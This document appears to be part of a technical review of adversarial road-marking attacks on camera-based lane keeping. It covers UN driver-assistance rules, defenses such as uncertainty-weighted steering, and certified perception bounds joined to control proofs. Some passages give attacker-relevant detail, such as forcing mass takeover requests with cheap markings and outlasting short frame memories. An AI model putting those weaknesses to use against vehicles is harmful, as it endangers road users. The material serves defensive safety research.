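*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers Level 2 systems that control both steering and speed. The manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, the conditions within which it is designed to work. If the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must immediately notify the driver, end its assistance in a controllable way and switch to stand-by. The manufacturer must also prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active steering. If the car begins to cross a lane marking at a system boundary while the driver is not steering, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support.

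If the system cannot detect a boundary, the manufacturer must document that boundary and justify to the approval authority why this does not affect safe operation. This could be the most relevant provision for road patches if the authority treats a misleading road surface as a boundary.

Regulation 171 also requires that the driver can control the effects of the system's actions, allowing for reaction time, but its numerical limits do not guarantee this. Sideways acceleration may normally reach 3 m/s² and may change by an average of up to 5 m/s³ over half a second. A car that starts out straight and steers at both limits moves 0.285 m sideways in 0.7 s and 0.735 m in just under 1 s, which is about as fast as the reference attack. For the car to take 2.5 s to move 0.735 m under steadily increasing acceleration, the acceleration can rise at only 0.28 m/s³. At that rate, a car travelling at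 110 km/h would need more than 6 s to reach the sideways acceleration needed for a bend with a radius of 500 m.

Driver monitoring under the regulation does not ensure a 2.5 s reaction either. The system does not have to ask drivers to look at the road until they have looked away for 5 s, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 153 m. It must intensify this request within another 3 s. In the 2024 version, the system asks drivers to put their hands on the wheel after their hands have been off it for 5 s, or up to 10 s if they are watching the road.

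Later amendments relax the hands-on requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an adopted proposal that lets systems skip hands-on requests and start maneuvers themselves. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW has since gained approval in Germany for a hands-off system under the regulation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules allowing system-initiated maneuvers with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all types of road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative objected that such extensions may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. For road patches, the concern is that more drivers will have their hands off the wheel when a patch starts to bend the detected lane line.

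### Rules for eyes-off driving

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without continuous supervision. They may operate only on roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and it lists missing lane markings among the unplanned events that require one. The procedure is as follows:

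1. The system issues the demand as soon as it detects the event.
2. It continues to drive and may slow down, but normally may not stop the car yet.
3. It intensifies the demand after 4 s at the latest.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk maneuver no earlier than 10 s after the demand. This maneuver brings the car to a standstill, with braking that should not exceed 4 m/s².

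A car that holds 110 km/h for 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 420 m and takes 17.6 s to stop. At 45 km/h, it travels about 145 m. The car has to steer itself the whole way, even if it issued the takeover demand because it can no longer rely on its lane lines. If the markings are not visible, the regulation allows the car to stop along "an appropriate trajectory" that takes account of traffic and road infrastructure, but leaves the manufacturer to decide how to find that trajectory.

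The system may start the maneuver immediately after a severe failure. That category is meant for very unlikely failures of essential components, such as an electronic control unit, so a misleading road surface would probably not qualify.

### Deliberately altered roads

The handover provisions of Regulation 157 do not mention deliberately altered roads. But the regulation's list of unplanned events is open-ended, so a patch that the system detects could count as one.

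The safety audit in Regulation 171 comes closer to covering road patches, because the authority must check that the manufacturer has considered situations in which a fault-free system misunderstands its surroundings, as well as cyberattacks that affect safety. A road patch fits the first description well. It is less clear whether it is also a cyberattack, since the attacker never touches the vehicle's electronics. Neither requirement specifies a test with altered markings, so two authorities could reasonably demand different evidence.

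The United States requires no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. The regulator might therefore learn of a weakness to road patches only after crashes or complaints.

### Holding the last trusted path

A car that abstains can follow a path it computed before the patch came into view, using wheel speeds and a gyroscope to track its position. If the car switches to this path 7 m before the 36 m patch, it has to follow it for 43 m. It covers that distance in 1.4 s at 110 km/h and 3.4 s at 45 km/h, so on the highway it would be past the patch before an average driver could respond.

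The error depends mainly on distance. Over 43 m, a heading error of 0.2° moves the car 15 cm sideways, and one of 0.5° moves it 38 cm. An offset of 15 cm is acceptable on both types of road, but 38 cm exceeds the margin in a narrow local lane. Unrecognized curves are a greater problem. If the stored path is straight but the road bends with a radius of 2 km, the car ends up 46 cm from the lane center over the same distance.

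The car must also store the path before the patch can affect it. If the car stores the path while the patch is still 30 m away, it has to follow that path for 66 m, and the same unrecognized bend causes an error of 1.1 m. Storing the path later shortens this distance but increases the risk that the patch has already altered the path. Following a stored path therefore suits short patches on straight roads or on curves that the car has already measured well. The path would not remain usable through the 10 s wait in Regulation 157.

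### Slowing down

At 45 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops within 20 m, so it could stop before the patch if the alarm came 27 m away. At 110 km/h, it needs 117 m to stop. If the alarm came 56 m before the patch, the car would still be traveling at about 84 km/h when the patch took effect.

Lower speed also gives the driver more time, but not in proportion to the drop in speed. If a limit on the steering rate determines how fast the attack can move the car sideways, the sideways offset grows with the square of the speed and the cube of time. Halving the speed from 110 km/h then lengthens the time to leave the lane by a factor of only 1.6, from 0.9 s to 1.4 s. To reach 2.5 s, the car would have to slow to about 24 km/h.

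Braking hard after every alarm would be dangerous on a busy road because ordinary surfaces could cause frequent false alarms. Gentle braking is easier to justify, especially if the car also keeps to a trusted path.

### Steering by uncertainty

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang et al., 2021) combined all three responses in OpenPilot. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Dirty Road Patch study. The team noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch but stayed fairly stable on clean roads. When confidence dropped, the original software relied more on the network's predicted driving path, which the patch also bent.

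Their version keeps the normal software while confidence is high. When confidence falls below a threshold, it estimates the uncertainty at each of the 192 points on a lane line. One part, the data uncertainty, comes from the variance that the network itself predicts. The other, the model uncertainty, comes from running the network 20 times with a random 20% of its units switched off and measuring how much the results vary. The total is

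σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

The software moves each lane line inward by σ_total and fits a curve to the shifted points, giving more weight to points with low data uncertainty. Because uncertainty grows with distance, the two curves usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular area. If U_L and U_R are the summed uncertainties along the left and right lines, the cautious path is

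p_cautious = (U_R p_L + U_L p_R) / (U_L + U_R)

Here p_L and p_R are the shifted lines. If the left line is three times as uncertain as the right one, it gets a weight of 25% and the right line 75%. The final path is then

p = (1 − c) p_cautious + c p_OpenPilot

where c is the overall confidence. At a confidence of 0.2, the cautious path contributes 80%.

The software also stores the network's outputs from the last seven frames (0.35 s) and uses the one with the highest confidence. The steering controller accounts for the shifted lines, and the car brakes at a set maximum rate while confidence is low. The process runs at about 20 Hz, but Jiao and colleagues do not describe a test on a car's own processor.

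On recorded images of a straight highway at 72 km/h, the original OpenPilot strayed by more than 1.5 m, and the new version reduced that deviation by about 67%. In the LGSVL driving simulator, the researchers varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels that the attack could change. The original software strayed by 0.8 to 1.2 m and the new version by 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91%. A car that strays by 0.4 m stays within a standard highway lane, but that deviation would be too much in a 2.7 m local lane.

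These are the most encouraging results for a complete response, but they depend on the confidence score. Jiao and colleagues report no attack designed to bend the lines while keeping confidence above the threshold. If such an attack worked, the car would never switch to the cautious path or brake. The short memory is also a weakness, because the average successful Dirty Road Patch attack lasted 18 frames. After the first seven, all stored outputs could come from images with the patch in view.

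The uncertainty range is not guaranteed to contain the true point either. Even if errors follow a normal distribution, a range of one standard deviation on each side contains the true point only about 68% of the time, and an attacker can cause errors that do not follow that distribution. A developer could keep the planner but replace this range with the certified median intervals from masked views. Those intervals could also trigger the switch when they become too wide.

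### Forcing handovers on purpose

A system that abstains readily gives an attacker an easier goal. A marking can force a handover just by making the detected lines uncertain, without bending them in a particular way. This may not require any knowledge of the network, and the same marking could affect many car models.

The harm depends on what the car does next. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel may find a sudden takeover request annoying, but in eyes-off driving, some drivers will not respond in time. If 1,500 cars an hour pass such a marking, 10% of them are driving themselves and 1% of those drivers fail to respond, the marking causes 150 takeover requests an hour and makes 1.5 cars an hour stop on or beside a motorway. If the car brakes hard at the first sign of uncertainty, as in the design by Jiao and colleagues, the attacker can cause a rear-end collision even when the driver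 is attentive.

People can already force handovers by covering or removing lane markings, since Regulation 157 treats missing markings as a reason for a transition demand. A sensitive detector would also let them do it with marks that leave the lane lines clearly visible. When a single car meets a real attack, a forced handover is better than an undetected lane departure. Across all cars, the balance also depends on how much more common the easier attack of forcing handovers would be, and there is little basis for estimating that.

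A stronger design has the car abstain only when masking a suspicious region changes the lane lines, so the attacker again needs a pattern that misleads the network. Certified recovery would go further by keeping the lane estimate unchanged, although a patch in view could still prevent the car from confirming the certificate.

The car could also respond in stages, first holding its trusted path and easing off the accelerator for the second or two it takes to cross a short patch, and asking the driver to take over only if the lines remain uncertain. A cheap marking would then usually slow the car slightly instead of forcing a handover. This delay is reasonable only while the stored path is reliable, so the car would have to ask the driver sooner on a curve. Cars could also report where they abstain, so that a road crew can inspect the surface and remove the marking, whether or not someone put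 it there on purpose.

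## From perception bounds to a bound on lane departure

A perception bound is a guaranteed limit on the error of the estimated lane position or heading. To protect the car, the steering must also keep it in its lane for every error within that limit.

### What steering needs from the image

Correct pixel labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for staying in lane. If a patch moves both detected lane lines outward by 0.3 m, many pixels are wrong, but the midpoint between the lines doesn't change. The car can also drift when every pixel is labeled correctly, if the software assumes the wrong camera angle. A yaw error of 1° shifts a point 20 m ahead by 0.35 m, which is more than the 0.285 m that a car has to spare in a narrow local lane.

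A simple lane-keeping controller uses the offset y, which is the car's sideways distance from the lane center, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. The network estimates these as ŷ and θ̂, and the controller turns the estimates into a steering angle. The car then moves, and the next image shows the road from a new position. In this closed loop, an error in one frame also changes the images the camera captures later.

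### A worked example

Hsieh and colleagues describe the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the tires do not slip sideways. With speed v, wheelbase L, steering angle δ and time step Δt, the offset of the front axle and the heading error change as follows:

y_new = y + v sin(θ + δ) Δt

θ_new = θ + (v/L) sin δ Δt

Their steering law is the Stanley controller, a standard method. With offsets and angles counted as positive to the left, it sets

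δ = −θ̂ − arctan(Kŷ/v)

The gain K determines how strongly the car steers back toward the center. Hsieh and colleagues use 0.45 per second.

Suppose the heading estimate is correct but the offset estimate is wrong by e, so ŷ = y + e. For small angles, the offset then changes at a rate of −K(y + e), and the car stops drifting when y = −e. A constant error of 0.3 m therefore leaves the car 0.3 m off center in the opposite direction. A car that starts in the center drifts 0.11 m in the first second and passes the 0.285 m limit after 6.7 s.

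With this law, an error that varies over time can move the car no farther from the center than a constant error of the same maximum size. If the error never exceeds some limit in either direction, a car that starts within that distance of the center stays within it. To guarantee that the car stays in its lane, the perception bound must therefore be below 0.735 m in a standard highway lane and 0.285 m in a narrow local lane.

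A patch might also hold the reported offset constant, rather than the error. If the network reports an offset of 1 m in every frame, wherever the car is, the car keeps drifting at 0.45 m/s. It leaves the local lane in 0.6 s and the highway lane in 1.6 s. The error grows as the car moves, so a perception bound rules this attack out.

Heading errors matter more at higher speeds. If the heading estimate is wrong by η radians, the car settles vη/K to one side. The combined effect, e + (v/K)η, equals the error in the lane center's estimated position v/K ahead on a straight road. The table gives v/K for K = 0.45 and converts the two lane margins to pixels at that distance, using OpenPilot's focal length of 910 pixels.

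| Speed | Distance v/K | 0.285 m in pixels | 0.735 m in pixels | Offset from a 0.5° heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 20 m | 13 | 34 | 0.17 m |
| 45 mph | 45 m | 6 | 15 | 0.39 m |
| 65 mph | 65 m | 4 | 10 | 0.56 m |

The common benchmark tolerance of 20 pixels equals 0.44 m at 20 m away. A lane detector could therefore score 100% and still steer the car out of its lane on a local road.

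A higher gain brings the relevant point closer, to 29 m at 65 mph with K = 1, but makes the car react more sharply to small errors. The model is less realistic at highway speeds, where tires slip and the steering takes time to respond. These delays can make a car overshoot, and an attacker who reversed the error at the right moments might push the car farther than the perception bound. A proof for a production car would need a model that includes these delays.

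### When the estimate is briefly uncertified

Some frames may have no certificate, and the lane estimate in those frames could be anything, so only the steering limits constrain the car. Suppose the car starts in the center, parallel to the lane, and its sideways acceleration can rise at a steady rate j. Over an uncertified period T, it can move jT³/6 sideways.

The car still has sideways speed at that point. Even if the controller immediately steers back at the same rate, the car keeps moving sideways for another 2.4T. The deviation peaks at about 1.94jT³, nearly twelve times its value at the end of the uncertified period.

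In the next table, j is 5 m/s³, the average limit in UN Regulation 171, and sideways acceleration is capped at 3 m/s². The table gives the longest uncertified period that keeps the car within each margin.

| Margin | Counting only the uncertified period | Including recovery | Camera frames, including recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.285 m | 0.70 s | 0.31 s | 6 |
| 0.735 m | 0.98 s | 0.42 s | 8 |

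Successful attacks in the Dirty Road Patch study took 18 frames on average, so a certificate that lapsed for even half that time could be too weak.

The software can delay lane departure by limiting how far the estimate may stray from a stored path that the patch cannot alter. In the bicycle model, if the error cannot exceed 1 m, a car with K = 0.45 takes 0.75 s to leave the local lane and 3 s to leave the highway lane. With a limit of 0.5 m, the car takes 1.9 s to leave the local lane and never leaves the highway lane.

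### A proof for LaneNet and the Stanley controller

Hsieh and colleagues combined the bicycle model and the Stanley controller with LaneNet, in a simulation of a small electric car traveling at 2.8 m/s, or about 10 km/h. They did not analyze the network itself. Instead, they replaced the camera and LaneNet with error sets, which state what estimates the controller may receive in each state of the car. They built the sets in three steps:

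1. They divided all states with offsets up to 1.2 m and heading errors up to 15° into cells, for example 80 cells of 0.3 m by 3°.
2. For each cell, they compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values in at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula for the typical estimate. This gave the center of the error set.
3. An optimizer searched for the estimate closest to that center that would make the controller violate a safety condition. They set the radius of the error set just below this distance.

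In the main version, the safety condition is that |θ + arctan(Ky/v)|, the size of the steering correction the car really needs, does not grow from one time step to the next. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, confirmed that the code for the controller and the car model meets this condition for every estimate in the sets.

The error sets describe how wrong LaneNet may be, and the researchers measured separately how often its estimates fell within them. With the finest division, into 160 cells, the sets in several cells contained more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates. Smaller cells and less varied roads improved the match. But in a band of cells that included centered, straight driving, the sets were too small to contain most estimates.

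The safety condition explains this band. If the car is parallel to the lane and 0.3 m off center, the correction does not grow as long as the car steers back toward the center, so the estimate may understate the offset by up to 0.3 m. At 5 cm off center, the estimate may understate the offset by only 5 cm, and in the exact center no error is allowed. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the car is already well placed near the center. It is more serious in a narrow local lane, where the whole 0.285 m margin fits inside one 0.3 m cell beside the center.

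The proof also defines staying in lane generously. It allows the middle of the front axle to be up to 2 m from the center of a 4 m lane and does not account for the car's width, so a car could be halfway across the line and still count as in its lane. The same method gave a similar pattern for a farm robot that drives between crop rows at 1 m/s with 0.228 m to spare on each side.

All the road images came from a simulator and showed straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn. Hsieh and colleagues caution that the share of estimates inside the sets is not a probability of safe driving, because real driving may involve a different mix of conditions.

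### Perception contracts

Later work calls such an error set a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions. Conformance means the set contains every estimate the network produces in a stated range of environments. Correctness means the controller keeps the system in a safe region for every estimate in the set. The LaneNet study verified correctness with CBMC but could only measure conformance on sample images.

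A moving car has an estimate of its state but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract by finding, for each estimate, the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in that set. They learn these sets from data with a Bayesian neural network, which outputs a range of values rather than a single value.

The researchers tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, using LaneNet to detect the lane and YOLO to detect the car ahead. Of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the method prevented the violation in 33. The average completion time of these corrected scenarios rose by 2.8%. The researchers suggest that the method failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not always contain the true state.

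This approach would be harder to use for steering than for following distance. If the car ahead might be close, braking is the cautious choice. But a range of possible offsets can extend toward both edges of the lane, and steering away from one edge takes the car closer to the other. Even a cautious lane controller therefore needs a narrow range.

### Reachability of vision-based controllers

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can get into, or which starting states lead to an unsafe one. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) applied it to an airplane that a neural network steers along a runway at 5 m/s. They used a flight simulator to render the camera image at each point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of positions and headings. From the network's response at each point, they computed the starting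 states from which the airplane would leave the runway.

Compared with perfect perception, the network caused the most additional failures near the runway's edges. When the airplane there pointed away from the center line, its camera captured little of the runway, and the position estimates were poor. Researchers could use the same approach to test a known road patch by inserting it into simulated images and mapping every starting state from which it makes the car leave its lane, but the map would apply only to that patch.

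In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced TaxiNet, a 24-layer network for steering airplanes on taxiways, with a table of error probabilities from 11,108 images. They then used a model checker, which examines all possible sequences of states, to compute the probability that the airplane leaves the taxiway. They also tested a check on the network's internal values. When an image failed the check, the system read the camera again, and it aborted after several failures in a row. The check passed 82% of images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on all images.

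The model assumes that the images represent real operation and that errors in successive steps are independent given the airplane's state. When the airplane was heading straight, the network classified it as turned to one particular side in 30% of images. Under these assumptions, five such errors in a row would have a probability of only 0.3% if the airplane were heading straight each time, but a patch could cause the same error in every frame.

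Two studies from 2025 pass bounds through the controller's network instead of replacing it. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues trained a second network to generate camera images from the car's state and ten numbers that represent lighting, road texture and other variation. For each of 2,000 sampled starting states, a verification program checked whether the car stays in its lane for a set number of steps, whatever those ten numbers are. Even if all 2,000 passed, a sample of that size would support a guarantee for only 97% of starting states, at 95% confidence.

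The guarantee also assumes that the generator can produce a close match to every real image. For lane following, the generator was trained on 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator, and this training gives no reason to expect that it can closely match an image of a road with an adversarial patch.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does not use a learned generator. The method divides the scene into known objects, such as a cart and a pole, and bounds every pixel as these objects move or rotate. At the largest image size, computing the bounds for one time step took 4 to 26 s. The bounds stayed useful for several time steps but became looser over time. A patch with unknown content does not fit this method, because the objects in the scene must be known.

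The table compares the size of these systems.

| Work | Task | Image size in pixels | Treatment of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Lane keeping in simulation | 512 × 256 | Replaced by error sets |
| Chakraborty and Bansal | Airplane taxiing | 360 × 200 | Run on about a million simulated images |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Airplane taxiing | 360 × 200 | Replaced by error probabilities |
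| Ma and colleagues | Lane following, airplane taxiing | 16 × 8, grayscale | Analyzed directly |
| Estornell and colleagues | Balancing a pole and similar tasks | Up to 100 × 100 | Analyzed directly, six layers |

OpenPilot's 512 × 256 input has about 1,000 times as many pixels as the images Ma and colleagues used, and 13 times as many as the largest ones Estornell and colleagues used. Replacing a production lane network with an error set is currently the more realistic option.

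### Whether the proofs cover an attacker

An error set learned from ordinary images offers no protection against a patch, because an attacker looks for the rare image that produces an estimate outside that set. The correctness proof is still valid, but its assumption about the network no longer holds.

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) does include an attacker. Its system predicts the road's grip from a camera image and uses the prediction to keep the car centered in its lane. Median smoothing, described earlier for lane positions, gives an interval for the prediction under attack. The prediction can also be wrong by up to β without an attack, so the researchers extend the interval where necessary to reach at least β on each side of the median prediction. An adaptive controller then keeps the car stable for any grip within the interval.

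They also distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. Mistaking a sunny road for a rainy one only makes the car more cautious, while the opposite mistake can be dangerous. A certificate therefore doesn't have to rule out every change in the prediction.

The method has two weaknesses against road patches. The guarantee for the interval holds for changes of any ℓ2 norm, but larger changes widen the interval and make the controller perform worse. A patch has such a large ℓ2 norm that the interval could become too wide to be useful. The method also assumes that the controller already knows the car's offset and heading, which a road patch falsifies. However, the method has the right structure for lanes, with a certificate that supplies an interval and a control proof that covers every value in it.

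### Joining a patch certificate to the control proof

A patch certificate for lane perception could supply the worst-case error set that ordinary images cannot. Suppose it guarantees that a patch moves the estimated lane center by at most r at the distance the steering law uses. If the estimate on a clean road can be off by up to β, the error set covers every position within β + r of the true lane center. The certificate provides r, but β still has to come from tests on real roads.

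The control proof would also need a different safety condition, because the one Hsieh and colleagues used allows no error when the car is centered, so even a 1 cm patch bound would violate it. A suitable replacement is that the car never strays more than β + r from the center. The steering law in the worked example meets this condition, and a tool such as CBMC could check it for the actual controller code.

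The certificate must also apply at every position the car might drift to, because it compares the patched road with the clean road as seen from the same place. Nobody can certify the images from all those positions in advance, but the car can compute an interval for each frame as it drives. The median intervals from masked views work here because they contain the clean estimate even when a patch is in view. The combined guarantee would then be that the car stays in its lane if the intervals are narrow enough in all but a few consecutive frames.

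The following budget shows how narrow they would have to be. It adds the deviation from an uncertified period to β + r. This sum is only approximate because the car may already be moving sideways when the period begins.

| Road | Clean error β | Patch bound r | r in pixels | Margin left | Uncertified frames allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local lane, 20 mph | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 4.6 at 20 m | 0.085 m | 4 |
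| Highway lane, 65 mph | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 2.8 at 65 m | 0.335 m | 6 |

The highway lane allows twice the error in meters but less in pixels, because the steering law uses a point more than three times as far away. A controller that used a closer point would be easier to certify. The budget also leaves nothing for camera calibration errors, and a 0.5° yaw error alone would use up the remaining margin in either case.

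### Attacks that fail at the level of the whole vehicle

An attack can defeat the lane network without moving the car far. Nguyen and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded against a detector but sometimes had no effect on the complete driving system, which also included tracking, planning and control. In their own tests on small cars, delaying or dropping camera images greatly reduced the frame rate but hardly changed the steering, because the cars moved so slowly that an old image was still nearly correct.

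A single misread frame hardly moves a car, and errors in every frame do little harm if they keep changing direction. In the worked example, if the estimated lane position is off by 1 m in every frame, to the left or right at random, a car processing 20 frames a second stays within about 0.2 m of the center about 95% of the time. But a constant error of 0.3 m takes it out of a local lane.

At 20 m, a benchmark with a 20-pixel tolerance would count the first detector as wrong in every frame and the second as right in every frame. For steering, it is therefore more important that a defense prevent sustained errors in one direction than isolated ones.

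These failed attacks do not show that a vehicle is safe, because an attacker can design a patch for the whole loop of perception and control, as Sato and colleagues did with the Dirty Road Patch.
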